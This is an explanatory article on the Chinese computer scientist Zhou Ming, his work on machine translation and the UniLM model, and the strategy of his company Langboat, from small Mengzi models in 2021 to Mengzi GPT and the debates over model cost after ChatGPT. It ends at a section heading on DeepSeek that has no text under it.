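# Zhou Ming on small and large language models, and Langboat's strategy

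## Zhou Ming's career and the founding of Langboat

Zhou Ming is a Chinese computer scientist who has worked since the mid-1980s on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. He led language research at Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, for about two decades, and in 2019 he was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. In June 2021, after some thirty-five years in which the field changed its basic method more than once, he founded Langboat, a Beijing company that sells language software to businesses. Its products use language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict words and can then translate, summarise or answer questions. Since then Zhou has argued in public about how large such a model needs to be, and about what a startup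 can achieve against companies with far more money and computing power.

### From hand-written rules to neural networks

Zhou began graduate work at the Harbin Institute of Technology in 1985, under Li Sheng. In a lecture to the ACL, *Translating Today into Tomorrow*, Li (2015) recalled that Zhou first planned to work on document search by extracting words from Chinese texts. Zhou spent more than a month reading earlier work in the National Library in Beijing, and came back disappointed because the existing methods suited only English. He and Li decided to translate the Chinese into English, apply the English methods, and translate the results back if necessary.

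The detour became the team's project, and after three years they had CEMT-I, a Chinese-English translation system that ran on an IBM PC XT. It had fewer than a thousand rules and a dictionary of 30,000 entries, and it could handle eight kinds of Chinese sentence. Langboat's biography of its founder, *Ming Zhou*, credits him with "China's first" Chinese-English system, but elsewhere calls it one of the earliest. The softer wording is safer, since Li describes CEMT-I as a team's work, and Dong (2007), in *China's MT in the 1970s and the 1980s*, mentions FAJRA, a program that two Chinese researchers built in Grenoble around 1980 to translate from Chinese into several languages.

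In the 1990s, while he held a post at Tsinghua University, Zhou also led the development of J-Beijing, a Chinese-Japanese translation program, for the Osaka software firm Kodensha. (The biography dates this work to 1993–1999, Langboat's company page to 1996–1999.) J-Beijing again relied on rules, in this case about which words in a sentence depend on which others. Langboat claims it became the market leader in Japan. Kodensha released a seventh version in April 2011 (*Chinese translation software "J Beijing 7" is now on sale!*, 2011), and that version's product page, *Chinese translation software J-Peking 7*, lists support for Microsoft Office 2024.

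Zhou joined Microsoft in September 1999. His group began working on statistical translation, in which a program uses large collections of translated text to estimate how phrases are usually translated. After 2012, the group gradually moved to neural networks. Langboat's account of these years is a list of successes, including a top ranking for Chinese-English translation in a 2008 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the group shared with other research teams.

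A smaller project from 2005, a system for completing Chinese couplets, bears more directly on Zhou's later work. The second line of a couplet must match the first in length and word divisions, and each word must correspond to its counterpart in meaning and grammar. Zhou treated the first line as a sentence to "translate" into the second, then filtered out candidates that broke these rules. In his lecture, Li cited the system as an example of translation methods spreading to other problems. It was also an early case of a machine writing text under strict constraints, which business customers would later want from Langboat.

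The group also did research for chatbots. According to Synced's *Zhou Ming, Assistant Director of Microsoft Research Asia NLP Resigns* (2020), XiaoIce in China, Rinna in Japan and Tay in the United States had a combined 200 million users. The article also credited Zhou with more than 180 papers at leading conferences and journals.

### Parameters, pre-training and fine-tuning

Suppose a bank wants a program that sorts news about companies into good and bad. A neural network turns each story into numbers and calculates with them. Training gradually changes the adjustable numbers in that calculation, called parameters, to bring the output closer to the right answer. If the bank trains a network from scratch on a few thousand stories that its staff have labelled, the network has to learn both what the words mean and how to sort the stories from those examples alone.

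Pre-training first teaches the network the language. A training program hides a word in an ordinary sentence, such as "fell" in "Profits fell sharply after the recall". The network predicts the missing word, and the program shifts the parameters towards the right answer. Because the hidden word is the answer, nobody has to label the text, and the network can train on an enormous quantity of writing. Fine-tuning then continues the training on the bank's labelled stories. In a network that represents each text as 1,024 numbers, a choice between two labels adds only 1,024 × 2 = 2,048 parameters to the hundreds of millions already set by pre-training. Fine-tuning adjusts both the new parameters and the old ones.

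By the end of 2019, there were three well-known ways to build such a model. All of them used the Transformer, a type of network that uses a step called attention to work out each word's meaning from the words around it.

Google's BERT predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it. In the sentence about profits, it uses both "profits" and "after the recall". This makes it good at classifying a text or finding an answer in a passage, but awkward for writing, where there are no words to the right yet. OpenAI's GPT uses only the words to the left. It predicts the next word, adds it to the text and repeats. The survey *Deep Learning Based Text Classification* (2020) therefore assigns BERT to understanding and GPT to generation. T5, by Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google, treats many language problems as turning one text into another. One part of the network reads the input in both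 directions, and a second part writes the output from left to right. T5 can therefore do the bank's sorting task by writing the word "bad".

### UniLM: one network for reading and writing

Zhou's group at Microsoft looked for a way to both understand and generate text with a single set of parameters. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2019) presented the result, UniLM, in *Unified Language Model Pre-training for Natural Language Understanding and Generation*, some months before T5 appeared. They started from the observation that these kinds of model differ in which words each position can use, and that a simple switch can control this.

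The switch sits inside the attention step. For every position in the text the network computes three lists of numbers: a query (roughly, what this position is looking for), a key (what it offers to others) and a value (the content it passes on). It compares each query with each key to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values by those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, and with d the length of a key, the calculation is

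softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

Here softmax turns scores into weights, and M is the mask, a grid with one entry for each pair of positions. An entry of 0 leaves the score unchanged. An entry of minus infinity makes the weight exactly zero, so the first position gets no information from the second. Changing the mask changes the kind of model but not its parameters.

| Training task | What a word may draw on | Share of training | Typical use |
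|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional | Every word in the input | 1/3 | Classification, finding answers in a passage |
| One direction | Itself and earlier words only, or itself and later words only | 1/6 each | Writing long texts |
| Sequence-to-sequence | In the source text, the whole source; in the target text, the whole source, itself and earlier target words | 1/3 | Summaries, writing questions and answers |

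In a sequence-to-sequence example, the source might be "profits fell" and the target "firm loses money". The program puts them in one row of eight positions: a start marker, the two source words, an end marker, the three target words and another end marker. "Profits" and "fell" can both draw on the first four positions. "Loses" can draw on the first six, which are the whole source with its markers, "firm" and "loses" itself. The mask hides "money" from "loses", because a network that could see the next word while learning to write would just copy it.

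UniLM had about 340 million parameters. The team started from the larger version of BERT and trained it further on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, using eight Nvidia V100 processors. They reported a speed of seven hours per 10,000 steps, so the full run of some 770,000 steps took around 540 hours, or a little over three weeks, not counting Google's earlier training of BERT. A university laboratory or a small company could have afforded such a run.

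UniLM did well on both kinds of task. On SQuAD 2.0, a test of finding answers in a passage, it scored 83.4 against BERT's 81.8. On a set of conversational questions, it scored 84.9 when fine-tuned to mark the answer in the text and 82.5 when fine-tuned to write the answer itself. The best earlier system in the comparison that wrote its answers scored 45.4. The gap between 82.5 and 45.4 probably comes more from pre-training, which the earlier system lacked, than from the masks.

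One experiment on summarising news text matters more for a company with little data. Dong and colleagues trained several models on only 10,000 labelled examples and scored their output by its overlap with human-written summaries. A Transformer with no pre-training scored 10.42. UniLM scored 30.56, and only 35.75 when trained on all 3.8 million examples. A pre-trained model of moderate size could therefore reach about 85 per cent of its full-data score with less than one per cent of the labelled data.

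Langboat calls UniLM "world-famous" and says Zhou led it. He is the eighth of the paper's nine authors, and the first four are credited with equal contributions. Heads of laboratories are often listed near the end, so his position is consistent with having led the group, but it is little evidence of who had the idea. He also co-wrote the sequel. *UniLMv2* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) refined the masking so that a single pass could train the network for both kinds of task, and reported new best results on a range of tests.

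### GPT-3 and the question of size

Both versions of UniLM, like BERT, needed fine-tuning for every new task, and few people expected this to change. In *My Early Encounters with AI* (2024), an engineer who joined a project on high-speed computer links in 2020 recalls that BERT was still the most popular language model that year. Most people did not believe in "large models" because experience with image recognition had taught them that networks stop improving beyond a certain size.

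OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model kept GPT's left-to-right design and had 175 billion parameters, about five hundred times as many as UniLM. Its size let users give it a new task through the input alone, without changing any parameters. The bank in the earlier example could type an instruction, three news stories each followed by "good" or "bad", and a fourth story with no label. GPT-3 would continue the text, most naturally with a label. The next user could ask the same model for a translation or a summary.

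GPT-3 still trailed the best fine-tuned models on many individual tests, but it changed the economics. Until then, a firm with twenty language tasks had needed twenty sets of labelled examples and twenty rounds of fine-tuning, all starting from one fairly cheap model. Now it seemed that a single very large model might cover all twenty with hardly any labelled data, though few organisations could afford to train one. After the launch of ChatGPT, Xia Ling, a partner at the Chinese venture firm Mingshi Capital, told the business site Huxiu that GPT-3 had been the real landmark in the series because one language model could do so many different things. Xia and the engineer were both speaking with hindsight. In 2020 it was unclear whether a business should want the large general model or the small fine-tuned one, and Zhou was about to start a company whose success would depend on the answer.

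### Leaving Microsoft

Zhou announced on his social media account on 17 December 2020 that he was leaving Microsoft after 21 years. He wrote, in Synced's translation, that he had joined the company wanting to build a first-rate language research group with his colleagues there and to help bring research in China and Asia up to world level. He added, "Now it seems that these two goals have been achieved." He moved to Sinovation Ventures, the Beijing investment firm of his former colleague Kai-Fu Lee, as chief scientist of its AI institute.

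Zhou gave a second reason later, in Sinovation Ventures' announcement *Sinovation Incubated NLP Startup Langboat Completed Pre-A Financing*. He cited the breakthrough in pre-trained models and the Chinese government's incentives for new companies, and concluded that "it is the right time for deep technology-based entrepreneurships". In the same announcement, Lee said that his firm had spent two years watching the rise of self-supervised learning, in which the training data contain their own answers, and that he thought it might help machines surpass human-level understanding of language.

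These are a farewell note and a fundraising statement, and both kinds of writing tend to be positive. Zhou does not explain in either why he could not pursue pre-trained models at Microsoft, where his group had just built two. One can conclude from his words only that he thought his work as a research leader was done and saw a commercial opening.

### Investors and first customers

Langboat was formally founded in June 2021, after some months of preparation inside Sinovation. The two stayed close, and Zhou and his two Langboat co-authors still used Sinovation e-mail addresses that October, when *Mengzi* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the company's first small Chinese models.

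Sinovation's AI institute led Langboat's seed round, and its Frontier Technology Fund led the angel round that followed. Outside investors first took the lead in the third round, a "pre-A" round of nearly RMB 100 million (roughly US$15 million) about a year after the founding. Lenovo Capital, the investment arm of the computer maker, and Eight Roads, a venture firm backed by the Fidelity group, led it together, and Sinovation took part again. Langboat's investors also include a Scientists Fund and Zhongguancun Science City, an investment company funded by the party committee and government of Beijing's Haidian district. Lee's praise of Langboat's progress as "beyond expectations" and Sinovation's description of Zhou as a top scientist of world rank therefore both come from parties with a stake in the company.

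Zhou told investors that he wanted to help the "mass working population" find, translate and analyse information, write reports and make decisions. In practice the buyers would be companies. Eight Roads' *Our investment in Langboat* describes the business as "high-performance, low-cost" language software for processing documents and for search within a particular industry. Sinovation named four partners:

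- Transn, a translation company, which was to use Langboat's machine translation;
- Contentnote, a subsidiary of the data firm DataStory, with which Langboat had launched a tool for writing marketing copy;
- Huawei Cloud, which had signed a strategic cooperation agreement;
- Straight Flush, a provider of financial information, which had signed one too.

The copywriting tool was the only joint product on the list that had already launched. Such cooperation agreements show which companies a young firm wants to work with, but they are weak evidence of sales. Langboat did come to consider itself a leader in finance, and its range has since moved on to software agents and knowledge bases for companies.

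Langboat offered its software as an internet service or as an installation on the customer's own machines. Installing it requires hardware that can run the model. A model the size of UniLM fits on a single graphics card, while one the size of GPT-3 needs a rack of expensive servers.

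## Why Langboat began with small models, 2021 to 2022

Hardware and the cost of training were both reasons for a young company to keep its models small. Zhou made the case in slides he presented at a seminar on large models with Zhang Zhuosheng, a doctoral student and Langboat intern who was also first author of the Mengzi paper. The slides are the closest source to a statement by Zhou himself, since most of what was published about Mengzi in 2021 came from the company, its investor or reporters.

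### What a large model cost

In *孟子轻量化预训练模型* ("Mengzi lightweight pre-trained models"), Zhou and Zhang collected estimates of training costs from public sources. The last column below divides each model's training cost by its size.

| Model | Year | Parameters (billions) | Training cost | Cost per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | 0.34 | $12,000 | $35,000 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 0.34 | $61,000 | $179,000 |
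| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 | $184,320 | $123,000 |
| T5 | 2019 | 11 | $1.3 million | $118,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 | $4.6 million | $26,000 |

GPT-3 was about 515 times the size of BERT and cost about 383 times as much. The slides list these increases as three orders of magnitude in size and two in cost, which understates the rise in cost, since 383-fold is closer to three orders. According to the slides, hardware had improved far more slowly than models had grown.

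The costs in the table depend on more than model size. XLNet, a rival to BERT, had as many parameters but cost five times as much, while GPT-3 cost less per parameter than BERT. Zhou and Zhang also attributed the costs to the quantity of text and the power of the processors. A company could therefore spend a lot on a small model by training it for long enough.

A developer pays the $4.6 million to train GPT-3 only once, and spread over a thousand customers that comes to $4,600 each, less than the table's figure for BERT. But a Chinese startup could not simply rent GPT-3. OpenAI did not offer its service in China (Ding and Xiao, 2023, *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*), and English made up 92.6 per cent of the words in the model's training text. Langboat would have had to train its own model, and the roughly $15 million it raised in 2022 would have paid for three such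 training runs, with little left over.

The slides also describe giant models as hard to adapt to particular tasks, expensive to deploy and wasteful of energy. The first criticism is debatable, since GPT-3's attraction was that it needed no fine-tuning, a point made on another slide. Zhou and Zhang may have meant that few companies could retrain such a model on their own documents. The expense of running one is a stronger objection because it lasts as long as the product. A model like GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every word it generates, so it does roughly 1,700 times as much calculation per word as Langboat's basic model, which has 103 million parameters. The slides give no figures for energy.

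### China's race for scale

Much of the Chinese industry was building larger models instead. The earliest of the 26 large Chinese models that Ding and Xiao studied was a 2.6-billion-parameter language model from December 2020, built by Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed institute. By the end of April 2021, Huawei and its partners had announced PanGu-α, with 207 billion parameters, which made it larger than GPT-3, according to AI Business' *Huawei has created the world's largest Chinese language model*. That summer BAAI announced WuDao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion. In October, within days of the Mengzi paper, Alibaba released M6-10T, with 10 trillion, and the server maker Inspur released Yuan 1.0, with 245 billion.

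These counts are not all comparable. M6-10T is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many parts, only a few of which process any given input. By Ding and Xiao's figures, it had 48 times as many parameters as PanGu-α but took less than a tenth of the computation to train. They also called WuDao 2.0 "overhyped". BAAI had released a series of separate models, but press reports described a single model that could do everything from writing text to folding proteins. No paper clearly described the model with 1.75 trillion parameters.

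Even the richest companies ran short of computing power. Huawei's team stopped training its largest model after 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about one token for every five parameters. The run used a little over a fifth as much computation as GPT-3's training, though GPT-3 was a smaller model. Alibaba planned to train its PLUG model on 128 Nvidia A100 processors for 120 days but stopped after 35. Ding and Xiao took these cases as evidence that a lack of computing power had held some Chinese models back. The cases support Zhou's argument about cost better than his own table does, because they show what happened when well-funded Chinese teams tried to train large models.

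### Small, fast, refined, specialised

Zhou and Zhang summed up Langboat's approach in four characters, 小快精专.

"Small" meant offering models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, so that customers could choose one to suit their hardware. "Fast" meant adapting models quickly. Eight RTX 3090s, graphics cards that Nvidia sold mainly to gamers, could adapt a base-sized model to a new field in about three days and to a new task in half a day. "Refined" meant putting more knowledge into a model of a given size. "Specialised" meant preparing a separate model for each field and each task, which would do better than a large general one.

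On those figures, a firm with twenty language tasks in one field would need 3 + 20 × 0.5 = 13 days on a single machine. That is little computing, but the total excludes the work of labelling examples for each task. Langboat's approach used less computing but took more of people's time.

The evidence for specialisation was thin. Langboat made a financial version of Mengzi by training the general model further on 20GB of financial news, company announcements and research reports. Zhang and colleagues compared it with RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained successor to BERT, on four kinds of financial task, such as finding relevant documents and recognising names. The financial model did best on all four, but beat RoBERTa by less than one point on each. At recognising names, it scored 88.53, against 88.51 for the general Mengzi. Three of the four tests used data that Langboat had collected, and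 none included a large general model, so they did not test the claim that a specialised model would beat one.

### How Langboat trained Mengzi

The Mengzi paper opens with a saying of Mencius about the limits of winning people over by force. Langboat improved the training and left the design of the network alone. The basic model copied the smaller version of RoBERTa, with twelve layers and 103 million parameters. Langboat chose this design partly for its customers, because a company that already ran a model of this type could switch to Langboat's parameters without changing its software.

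The team trained the model on 300GB of text from Chinese Wikipedia, news and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They first stripped out web code, addresses and emoji, converted traditional characters to simplified ones and removed duplicate articles. They used 32 Nvidia graphics cards with 24GB of memory each, while Huawei's group had used 2,048 processors. Training took a million steps, 90% of them on passages of up to 128 tokens and the rest on passages of up to 512, which take more computation. The paper does not give the training time or cost, so the table of prices above does not include Mengzi.

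The main exercise was BERT's prediction of missing words, with 15 per cent of the words hidden. Langboat added three things.

The first was grammar. An automatic tagging program, spaCy, marked each word's part of speech and picked out the names of people, places and organisations. In "Huawei opened a laboratory in Shenzhen", it would mark "opened" as a verb and "Huawei" as an organisation. The network had to predict these labels as well as the hidden words, and Langboat added up the errors:

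total error = error on hidden words + error on parts of speech + error on names

The reasoning was that existing models had not learned everything they could from their training text, and that explicit labels would help. A program supplied the labels, so the network would also have learned some of the program's mistakes.

The second addition was a sentence-order task, in which the network received two neighbouring sentences, sometimes swapped, and had to predict whether they were in the right order. The slides describe this task as effective. An older task from BERT, predicting whether one sentence follows another in the original text, had no clear effect.

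Langboat's third addition, and the most original, addressed a weakness in training a network to predict hidden words. If the program hides "fell" in "Profits fell sharply after the recall" and the network predicts "dropped", ordinary training counts the prediction as wrong, although the sentence still makes sense. The difficulty also varies a great deal, because hiding "the" does little damage to the sentence, while hiding both "profits" and "recall" leaves very little to go on. Langboat therefore estimated how far hiding words had changed each sentence and how close the network's version came to the original. It used both estimates to correct the gradient, which determines how far and in which direction training moves each parameter. According to the slides, this improved results on later tasks and made the model harder to fool by swapping in synonyms.

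It is hard to say how much the three additions contributed to Mengzi's results. Zhang and colleagues did not report results with any one of them left out. They also did not publish a formula for the gradient correction, but promised details in a later version. The results may come from the new exercises, or simply from long training on well-cleaned text.

### First place on CLUE

Mengzi became known for its results on CLUE, a public set of Chinese language tests with a ranking of submitted models. The left-hand pair of scores below compares the 103-million-parameter Mengzi with a RoBERTa of similar size, on questions that developers can use to check their own work. The right-hand pair compares a larger Mengzi, with about 1 billion parameters, with Huawei's Pangu on the ranking's official test questions.

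| CLUE task | RoBERTa | Mengzi, 103 million | Pangu | Mengzi, about 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions mean the same? (AFQMC) | 74.30 | 74.58 | 78.11 | 81.79 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (CMNLI) | 80.70 | 82.12 | 85.19 | 86.13 |
| Do these keywords fit a scientific abstract? (CSL) | 80.67 | 85.40 | 87.73 | 89.87 |
| Sort news headlines (TNEWS) | 57.51 | 57.97 | 72.07 | 75.06 |
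| Sort longer texts (IFLYTEK) | 60.80 | 60.68 | 65.19 | 65.08 |
| What does a pronoun refer to? (WSC) | 67.20 | 87.50 | 95.52 | 96.55 |
| Find the answer in a passage (CMRC) | 77.59 | 78.54 | 84.45 | 83.95 |
| Choose the missing idiom (CHID) | 83.78 | 84.16 | 93.25 | 96.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions on a text (C3) | 67.06 | 71.70 | 85.64 | 92.39 |

Mengzi, the small model, beat RoBERTa on eight of the nine tasks and trailed it by 0.12 points on IFLYTEK, despite the paper's claim of "consistent improvements on all the subtasks". The average gain was 3.7 points, and more than half of it came from the pronoun task. Without that task, the average gain falls to 1.6 points, which is still respectable for a model that costs no more to run than RoBERTa. This comparison is the paper's fairest test of the training method because the two models had nearly the same size and design.

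The larger Mengzi took first place in July 2021. Zhou and Zhang's slides gave its overall score as 84.261, against 83.046 for Pangu, and marked the models' scores as awaiting certification. Langboat's *Mengzi GPT* reproduces a ranking from 30 July in which Mengzi is also first, with 82.90. The totals differ because this ranking uses a slightly different set of tasks and a much lower score for sorting headlines. Mengzi trails the human score by 1.3 points in the slides and by 3.8 in the 30 July ranking.

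Mengzi's 1.2-point win over Pangu with perhaps a two-hundredth of the parameters is striking, but the comparison is rough, partly because the models' sizes are uncertain. The paper says the larger Mengzi followed RoBERTa's "large" design, which has about 355 million parameters, yet lists it at about a billion. It gives Pangu 200 billion, the size of PanGu-α, while the slides say only that it was in the hundreds of billions, and Huawei Cloud's *Pangu Large Models* later described the company's language model as having 100 billion.

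The sources also disagree about the size of Motian, the runner-up, from the search team of Tencent's QQ Browser. The slides give it tens of billions of parameters, while the paper and Langboat's website give it about one billion. Sinovation Ventures said publicly that Mengzi, with one billion parameters, had overtaken models with ten and a hundred billion. If Motian had only about a billion, Mengzi had displaced a leader of about its own size, and two small models had beaten Pangu. That would be better evidence that CLUE did not require a giant model, but weaker evidence that Langboat had found something special.

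Zhang and colleagues say they used some techniques on the larger model mainly to compete on the ranking. One was distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a "teacher" model. Elsewhere in the paper they reject distillation as a way to build light models, because training the teacher takes so much computing. They also added data, including a translated English question set for the passage task and extra example sentences for the idiom task. In their own trials on the passage task, distillation raised the score from 81.4 to 82.6, and added data brought it to 85.3. The total gain of 3.9 points is three times Mengzi's overall lead over Pangu.

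These techniques do not explain the whole score either. On the multiple-choice task, they raised the score in trials from 75.2 to 77.8, while the model in the ranking scored 92.39. The questions were different, but the paper does not explain the gap of nearly fifteen points. Other teams probably tuned their entries too. First place therefore shows that Langboat had a good small model and knew how to prepare it for a contest, but the published results do not show how much each contributed.

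### What CLUE did not measure

CLUE let teams fine-tune their models for each task, and every task had a fixed right answer. Small models do best under these conditions. Huawei's group had built PanGu-α as a Chinese counterpart to GPT-3 that could write text and take on new tasks from a few examples (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021, *PanGu-α*). When they tested versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters on tasks from a few examples, the larger one generally did better. CLUE's ranking did not measure that ability. Training of the 200-billion-parameter version had also stopped so early that beating it would not prove much about what a model of that size could do.

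The CLUE result supports narrower claims than people made about it. In 2021, a bank that wanted to sort news or extract names, and had labelled examples, had good reason to choose a small model. But the ranking was not evidence that the same model could draft an unfamiliar kind of report or follow an instruction it had not been trained on.

Zhou was more careful than some of the publicity. In *澜舟科技周明*, a December 2021 interview for the news site Huanqiu, Lin (2021) wrote that Mengzi could match or even surpass models with hundreds of billions of parameters. That claim is in the reporter's own words. The remarks she quotes from Zhou are about "cognitive intelligence", by which he meant reasoning based on an understanding of language, as opposed to recognising faces or speech. He said that such systems would help companies draw conclusions from their data and judge trends. The evidence he had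 did not quite match this claim, because CLUE mostly tested whether a model had understood a short text, and hardly tested whether it could reason towards a business decision.

Langboat did try to make small models more general. DataFunSummit's *Mengzi Lightweight Model Technology System and Advances in Small‑Scale and Retrieval‑Augmented Pretraining* summarises a talk by Wang Yulong, who also co-wrote the Mengzi paper, about a version with 200 million parameters. The company trained it on 27 datasets, rewritten as about 300 kinds of instruction, and it reportedly came first on ZeroCLUE, a ranking of models not fine-tuned on the test tasks. The summary gives no scores, and the tasks it mentions, such as judging sentiment and extracting names, are close to Langboat's usual work. Still, the result suggests that some of the limits that seemed to come from small models' size in 2021 came from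 their training. By 2026 a billion parameters were enough for a general chat model, such as OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B*.

Others in China also had doubts about model size. In January 2022, Huanqiu's *从炼大模型到大小模型协同进化* ("From building large models to large and small models evolving together") reported a forecast by DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute, that the race to increase parameter counts was slowing, partly because of energy use. DAMO expected large models to pass on their abilities to small ones, which would do the everyday work and send back results. This approach still required a large model, whereas Langboat had trained its basic Mengzi without one.

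Ding and Xiao say the race ended with Chinchilla, a model that Google's DeepMind published in 2022. Chinchilla showed that more training text could matter as much as more parameters, which was consistent with Langboat's view that size alone was a poor goal. But Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, seventy times Langboat's upper limit for a lightweight model at the time.

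## After ChatGPT: cost, niche markets and the gap with the United States, from 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By late May 2023, Chinese organisations had released 79 models with more than a billion parameters, according to a count that Lin Zhijia (2023) reported for the technology site TMTPost. All of them exceeded the limit Langboat had set for a lightweight model two years earlier.

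That March, Zhou told *China Daily* that Chinese startups joining this rush should not "chase large models and burn money". *ChatGPT fever sparks plans for better alternatives in China* (Cheng, 2023), which misspells Langboat as "Longboat", reported his advice. He said startups could better afford to spend several tens of millions of yuan training a model and then sell services tailored to each customer. Trying to surpass OpenAI "in an all-around way" was "not recommended for now", he said, and a company should instead find a niche market and go step by step.

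These remarks combine a claim about cost, a business plan and a judgement about China's position, and one can accept any of them without the others. Zhou was telling startups to train a model they could afford, not to stop training models.

### What several tens of millions of yuan could buy

In 2021, Zhou used the $4.6 million cost of training GPT-3 (some 32 million yuan, at about seven yuan to the dollar) in his slides to show how expensive large models had become. Less than two years later, he called roughly the same sum, "several tens of millions" of yuan, affordable.

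By then Langboat had raised several hundred million yuan in total, including a further investment led by Zhongguancun Science City that China Daily's *LangBoat completes Pre-A financing round* reported on 15 March 2023. A training run on the scale Zhou described would have cost perhaps a tenth of that total.

An estimate close to his appeared that spring in the introduction to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), Yu Lili's interview with Liang Wenfeng, a hedge-fund manager who had just founded the AI company DeepSeek. It put the cost of starting work on a large model at 50 million yuan, and each training run at about 10 million. But later in the interview, Yu asked Liang how he could sustain a business that cost $300 million to enter, about forty times the 50 million yuan.

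Liang's answer to a different question helps explain the difference. He said that a company that only wanted to reproduce existing models could work from published papers and open code, and succeed in a few tries or just fine-tune someone else's model. Research cost far more because it required many experiments and comparisons, and more processors and people to run them. Zhou's budget suited a company that followed published work, but it would not have paid for the research needed to overtake OpenAI. His estimate therefore makes sense only for a company that took his advice not to attempt that.

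### Chips and algorithms

Four days before the *China Daily* article, Zhou had spoken to the business news service Yicai about China's shortage of computing power. Qian (2023), in *Lack of High-End GPUs Stymies Chinese ChatGPT-Like Bot Developers*, reported Zhou's view that the shortage affected the whole industry, but that solving it would leave other problems. Zhou thought the key was to understand better how large models work, and to improve algorithms so that developers needed less computing power. "We can make big models even with very small GPUs," he said, referring to the graphics processors on which companies train models.

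Qian illustrated the shortage with MOSS, a chatbot from Fudan University, whose developers had 32 of Nvidia's A100 processors, while ChatGPT was based on 30,000. No plausible improvement in algorithms would have closed a gap of more than 900 to one by itself. Zhou's statement is more reasonable as a claim about which direction to take, since a Chinese laboratory could not buy enough processors but could do research on efficiency.

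Others quoted by Cheng put more weight on money and hardware. Ren Bobing of Sinovation Ventures thought Chinese startups were strong in product innovation but behind in computing power. Yin Qi, co-founder of the AI company Megvii, said the United States had more funding for long-term research, while Chinese companies had to earn money quickly. Zhou also mentioned processors and labour costs, but he did not estimate in either article how far China was behind. Two months later, *China-Made LLMs Lag Far Behind ChatGPT, Industry Sources Say* (Liu, 2023) reported a gap of one to two generations. Qiu Xipeng, who led the MOSS project, told Liu that Chinese models were similar to ChatGPT in conversation but fell short as tools for work.

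That last distinction mattered for Zhou's business plan because Langboat's customers wanted tools for work, and the company still needed a capable underlying model even with a niche strategy.

### From Mengzi to Mengzi GPT

Langboat released a ChatGPT-style model, Mengzi GPT, in March 2023, the same month as Zhou's advice. In December 2023, the company registered the model with China's internet regulator, and it then opened the service to the public. According to Sina Technology (2024), a second version came out in January 2024 in four forms: standard, lightweight, finance and code.

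Langboat trained the model differently from the 2021 models. After pre-training, it fine-tuned the model on examples of instructions and good answers, then carried out "alignment", further training meant to bring the model's answers closer to what people want. Like GPT-3, the model could take on many tasks from written instructions. Langboat's web page describes sizes from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, but it also still advertises models of 10 million to 1 billion, apparently left over from the earlier strategy.

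Kai-Fu Lee, whose firm had incubated Langboat, described the reasoning behind such a change when Langboat signed a cooperation agreement with the industrial software company AInnovation on 15 March 2023. Sinovation Ventures quoted him as saying that "AI 1.0" had needed many models, each limited to one field, whereas "AI 2.0" used a single foundation model with knowledge of many fields. This came close to rejecting Langboat's 2021 plan to prepare a separate model for each field and task. Langboat had made its model more general but still focused on niche markets, and the agreement covered manufacturing and finance.

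Langboat also still uses older BERT- and T5-type models in its products for extracting information and translating text.

Zhou explained the new direction mainly as a response to advances in the technology. In March 2024 he said that large models had become much more capable over the previous year, and predicted that 2024 would be the year businesses put them to use. He added "cost" to a slogan from the internet industry (focus, perfection, word of mouth and speed). He also put training and deployment costs first in his list of problems that a business model had to solve. He did not present any of this as a change of mind about small models.

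In August 2023, Langboat's Mengzi GPT led a ranking on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, with an average of 71.5. A model from Tsinghua University and the startup Zhipu scored 71.1, and GPT-4 scored 68.7. Of the five models in Langboat's table, Mengzi GPT had the highest scores in social science and the humanities but the lowest in science and engineering. It also came last on the hardest questions, with 48.8 against GPT-4's 54.9. Langboat had beaten OpenAI on questions about Chinese society and culture, a much narrower win than the all-round victory Zhou had advised against seeking.

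### What "small" meant by 2024

Langboat released the parameters of a model with 13 billion parameters in late March 2024, and those of an 8-billion-parameter model by early June. *Mengzi3-8B-Base* calls the smaller model "lightweight" and allows free commercial use, although the model was eight times the company's 2021 upper limit for a lightweight model and 78 times the size of the basic Mengzi.

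The rest of the industry had also come to judge a model's size relative to the largest models of the day. China Daily (2024) used "lightweight" for a "smaller large model", and compared such models to compact cars beside luxury sport utility vehicles.

In practice, though, customers still judged a model by the hardware they had to buy. The table below shows how much memory each model's parameters occupy at two bytes per parameter, a common format for running a model. A working system needs somewhat more.

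| Model | Released | Parameters | Memory for parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Mengzi | 2021 | 103 million | 0.2GB |
| Mengzi entered in CLUE | 2021 | about 1 billion | 2GB |
| Mengzi3-8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 16GB |
| Mengzi3-13B | 2024 | 13 billion | 26GB |
| Largest Mengzi GPT | 2023 or later | 100 billion | 200GB |

The 8-billion-parameter model fits on one 24GB RTX 3090, the card in Zhou and Zhang's 2021 slides. The 13-billion version is slightly too large for that card unless the customer compresses it, and the largest Mengzi GPT would need at least nine of them. By this measure, "small" had changed less than the parameter counts suggest, because it still meant a model that a company could run on a machine it might reasonably own.

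Langboat also reduced its costs by building on other companies' work. Langboat's *Mengzi3-13B-Base* describes a model based on the architecture of Llama, a family of models that Meta had released for others to use, with "continued" training on trillions of tokens in several languages. The word "continued" suggests that Langboat started from already trained parameters. Zhou had advised startups to spend tens of millions of yuan on a model, and open releases were already reducing the work they had to do themselves to build one.

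The open series then stopped. In July 2026, the newest model on Langboat's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, was still a chat version of Mengzi3-8B last updated in September 2024.

### DeepSeek's opposite choice

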